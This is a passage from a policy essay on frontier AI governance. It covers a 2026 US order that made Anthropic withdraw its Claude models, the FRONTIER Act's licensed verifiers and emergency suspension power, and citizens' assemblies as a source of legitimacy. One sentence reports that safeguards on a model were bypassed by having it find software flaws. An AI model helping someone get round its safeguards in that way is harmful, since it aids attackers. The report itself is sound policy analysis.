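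Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested the idea on a larger scale in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act. Companies that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. But they were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment, and companies with poor records rarely improved. Self-regulation therefore seems to work best when regulators inspect the whole industry regularly and seldom threaten individual companies.

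None of these studies is a randomised experiment, and the regulators had years of experience with known hazards. The pyramid also depends on small violations coming first, so that everyone has a chance to respond before a large one. If a harm could be irreversible the first time it happens, a regulator would have to start higher up the pyramid, with a test that a developer must pass before going ahead.

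### The June 2026 export-control order

In June 2026 the US government moved almost directly from persuasion to compulsion. An executive order on 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models and expressly ruled out mandatory licences. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreign employees of the company and foreign nationals living in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company shut off both models for everyone.

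According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. The think tank CEPA notes that the US and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release.

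The legal basis was uncertain. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable users only send prompts and receive answers, without seeing the model's weights or code. It adds that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, but the rules don't treat the mere possibility of access to technology as an export. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, although the order covered all foreigners. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more sympathetic, calling the authority plausible but the facts murky.

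Secrecy made it impossible to judge the government's motives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some to suspect the government was singling the company out.

The best defence of the order is that it was fast and reversible. If a model is helping attackers, a government can't wait months for a hearing. A company can also restore a model that runs on its own servers. According to DW, Anthropic did so on 1 July, after making security commitments that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed in a letter.

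The order also changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release it widely. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme was now voluntary in name only and warns that a president could secretly delay one company's model and approve a rival's. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the government finished its framework for these reviews in August but had still not published it by mid-October.

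### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would give the government a similar emergency power but specify when and how it may use it. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes three levels of duties for companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations:

- All of them would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
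- Those with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check that they follow it.
- Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge, every six months, whether the framework is good enough.

The last duty would fill a gap in the White House accord, whose auditors check only whether a company's controls work as the company intended. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences for shoddy or biased work. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, under which the government would set goals and private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them.

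Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does. The comparison below draws on the accounts above and on PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary of the bill.

| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Due process | A secret letter without detailed reasons, and 90 minutes to comply | A written finding and a fast court hearing, with the burden of proof on the government |
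| Predictability | No published standard or end date | Published definitions; orders last about 45 days at first and up to 90 when final, and are renewable |
| Routine intrusion | None | Verifiers see unredacted company records every six months |
| Intrusion in an emergency | Withdrew two models from all users | Could stop a model's release, development or use inside the company |

The act is much better on due process and predictability. It is more intrusive in normal times, but verifiers who already know a company could give the government better evidence than a rival's complaint would. They would also add the middle level of the pyramid, where a company learns about a problem and has time to fix it.

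One weakness of the bill is that each company would choose its own verifier, as factories in Gujarat chose their own pollution auditors. King expects companies to avoid slow or incompetent verifiers, but they may also avoid strict ones. The Commerce Department could assign verifiers instead. The bill also gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, which removes another reason to be careful, and it doesn't protect employees who tell verifiers about a danger.

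Its definition of a frontier model may be the biggest problem. The definition sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which officials could raise but not lower. By Faisal's account, most of 2026's Claude models already fall below it, so even the emergency power might not cover them. King suggests that the definition also include any model that scores high enough on tests for dangerous abilities.

A licensing law could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections.

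*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus in Congress partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

### Who has the right to steer

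Nobody elected Amodei, Moskovitz or Hinton, but they don't need a mandate when they only try to persuade, because everyone else is free to ignore them. A donor's money does give some opinions a much larger audience, so the public should at least know who is paying.

Founders have a weaker claim when they decide what to build, because the people who would suffer from a mistake can't refuse. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues warn that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power and decision-making in an engineering elite. Expertise doesn't solve this. As the philosopher David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Elections don't settle the matter either, since an elected government issued the secret order in June.

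A citizens' assembly is one way to find out what the public would decide after hearing the evidence. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the population. Experts and campaigners can make their case to the members but get no other special deference. In 2016 and 2017, 99 Irish citizens spent five weekends considering the country's near-total ban on abortion, a subject politicians had avoided for decades. Of those who voted, 64 per cent favoured allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In a 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution.

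Governments don't always follow an assembly's advice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–20 climate convention "without a filter", then rejected three of the 149 and weakened many others. The OECD's *Catching the Deliberative Wave* (2020) collected 289 examples of such bodies, but had information on what happened to the recommendations for only 55. In about three-quarters of those 55 cases, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. The true rate is probably lower, since organisers are more likely to keep records of success.

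In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. Researchers then trained one model on each set. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model with the public's rules showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle from this work, on disability rights, to Claude's rules. The public had some influence, but Anthropic set the question and decided what to adopt.

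An assembly would be better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable than to choosing a limit on perplexity. Ireland needed more than a year to get from its assembly's vote to a referendum, which is too slow for an emergency. But legislators could ask an assembly to decide the acceptable level of risk in advance, and require licensed verifiers to apply its decision.
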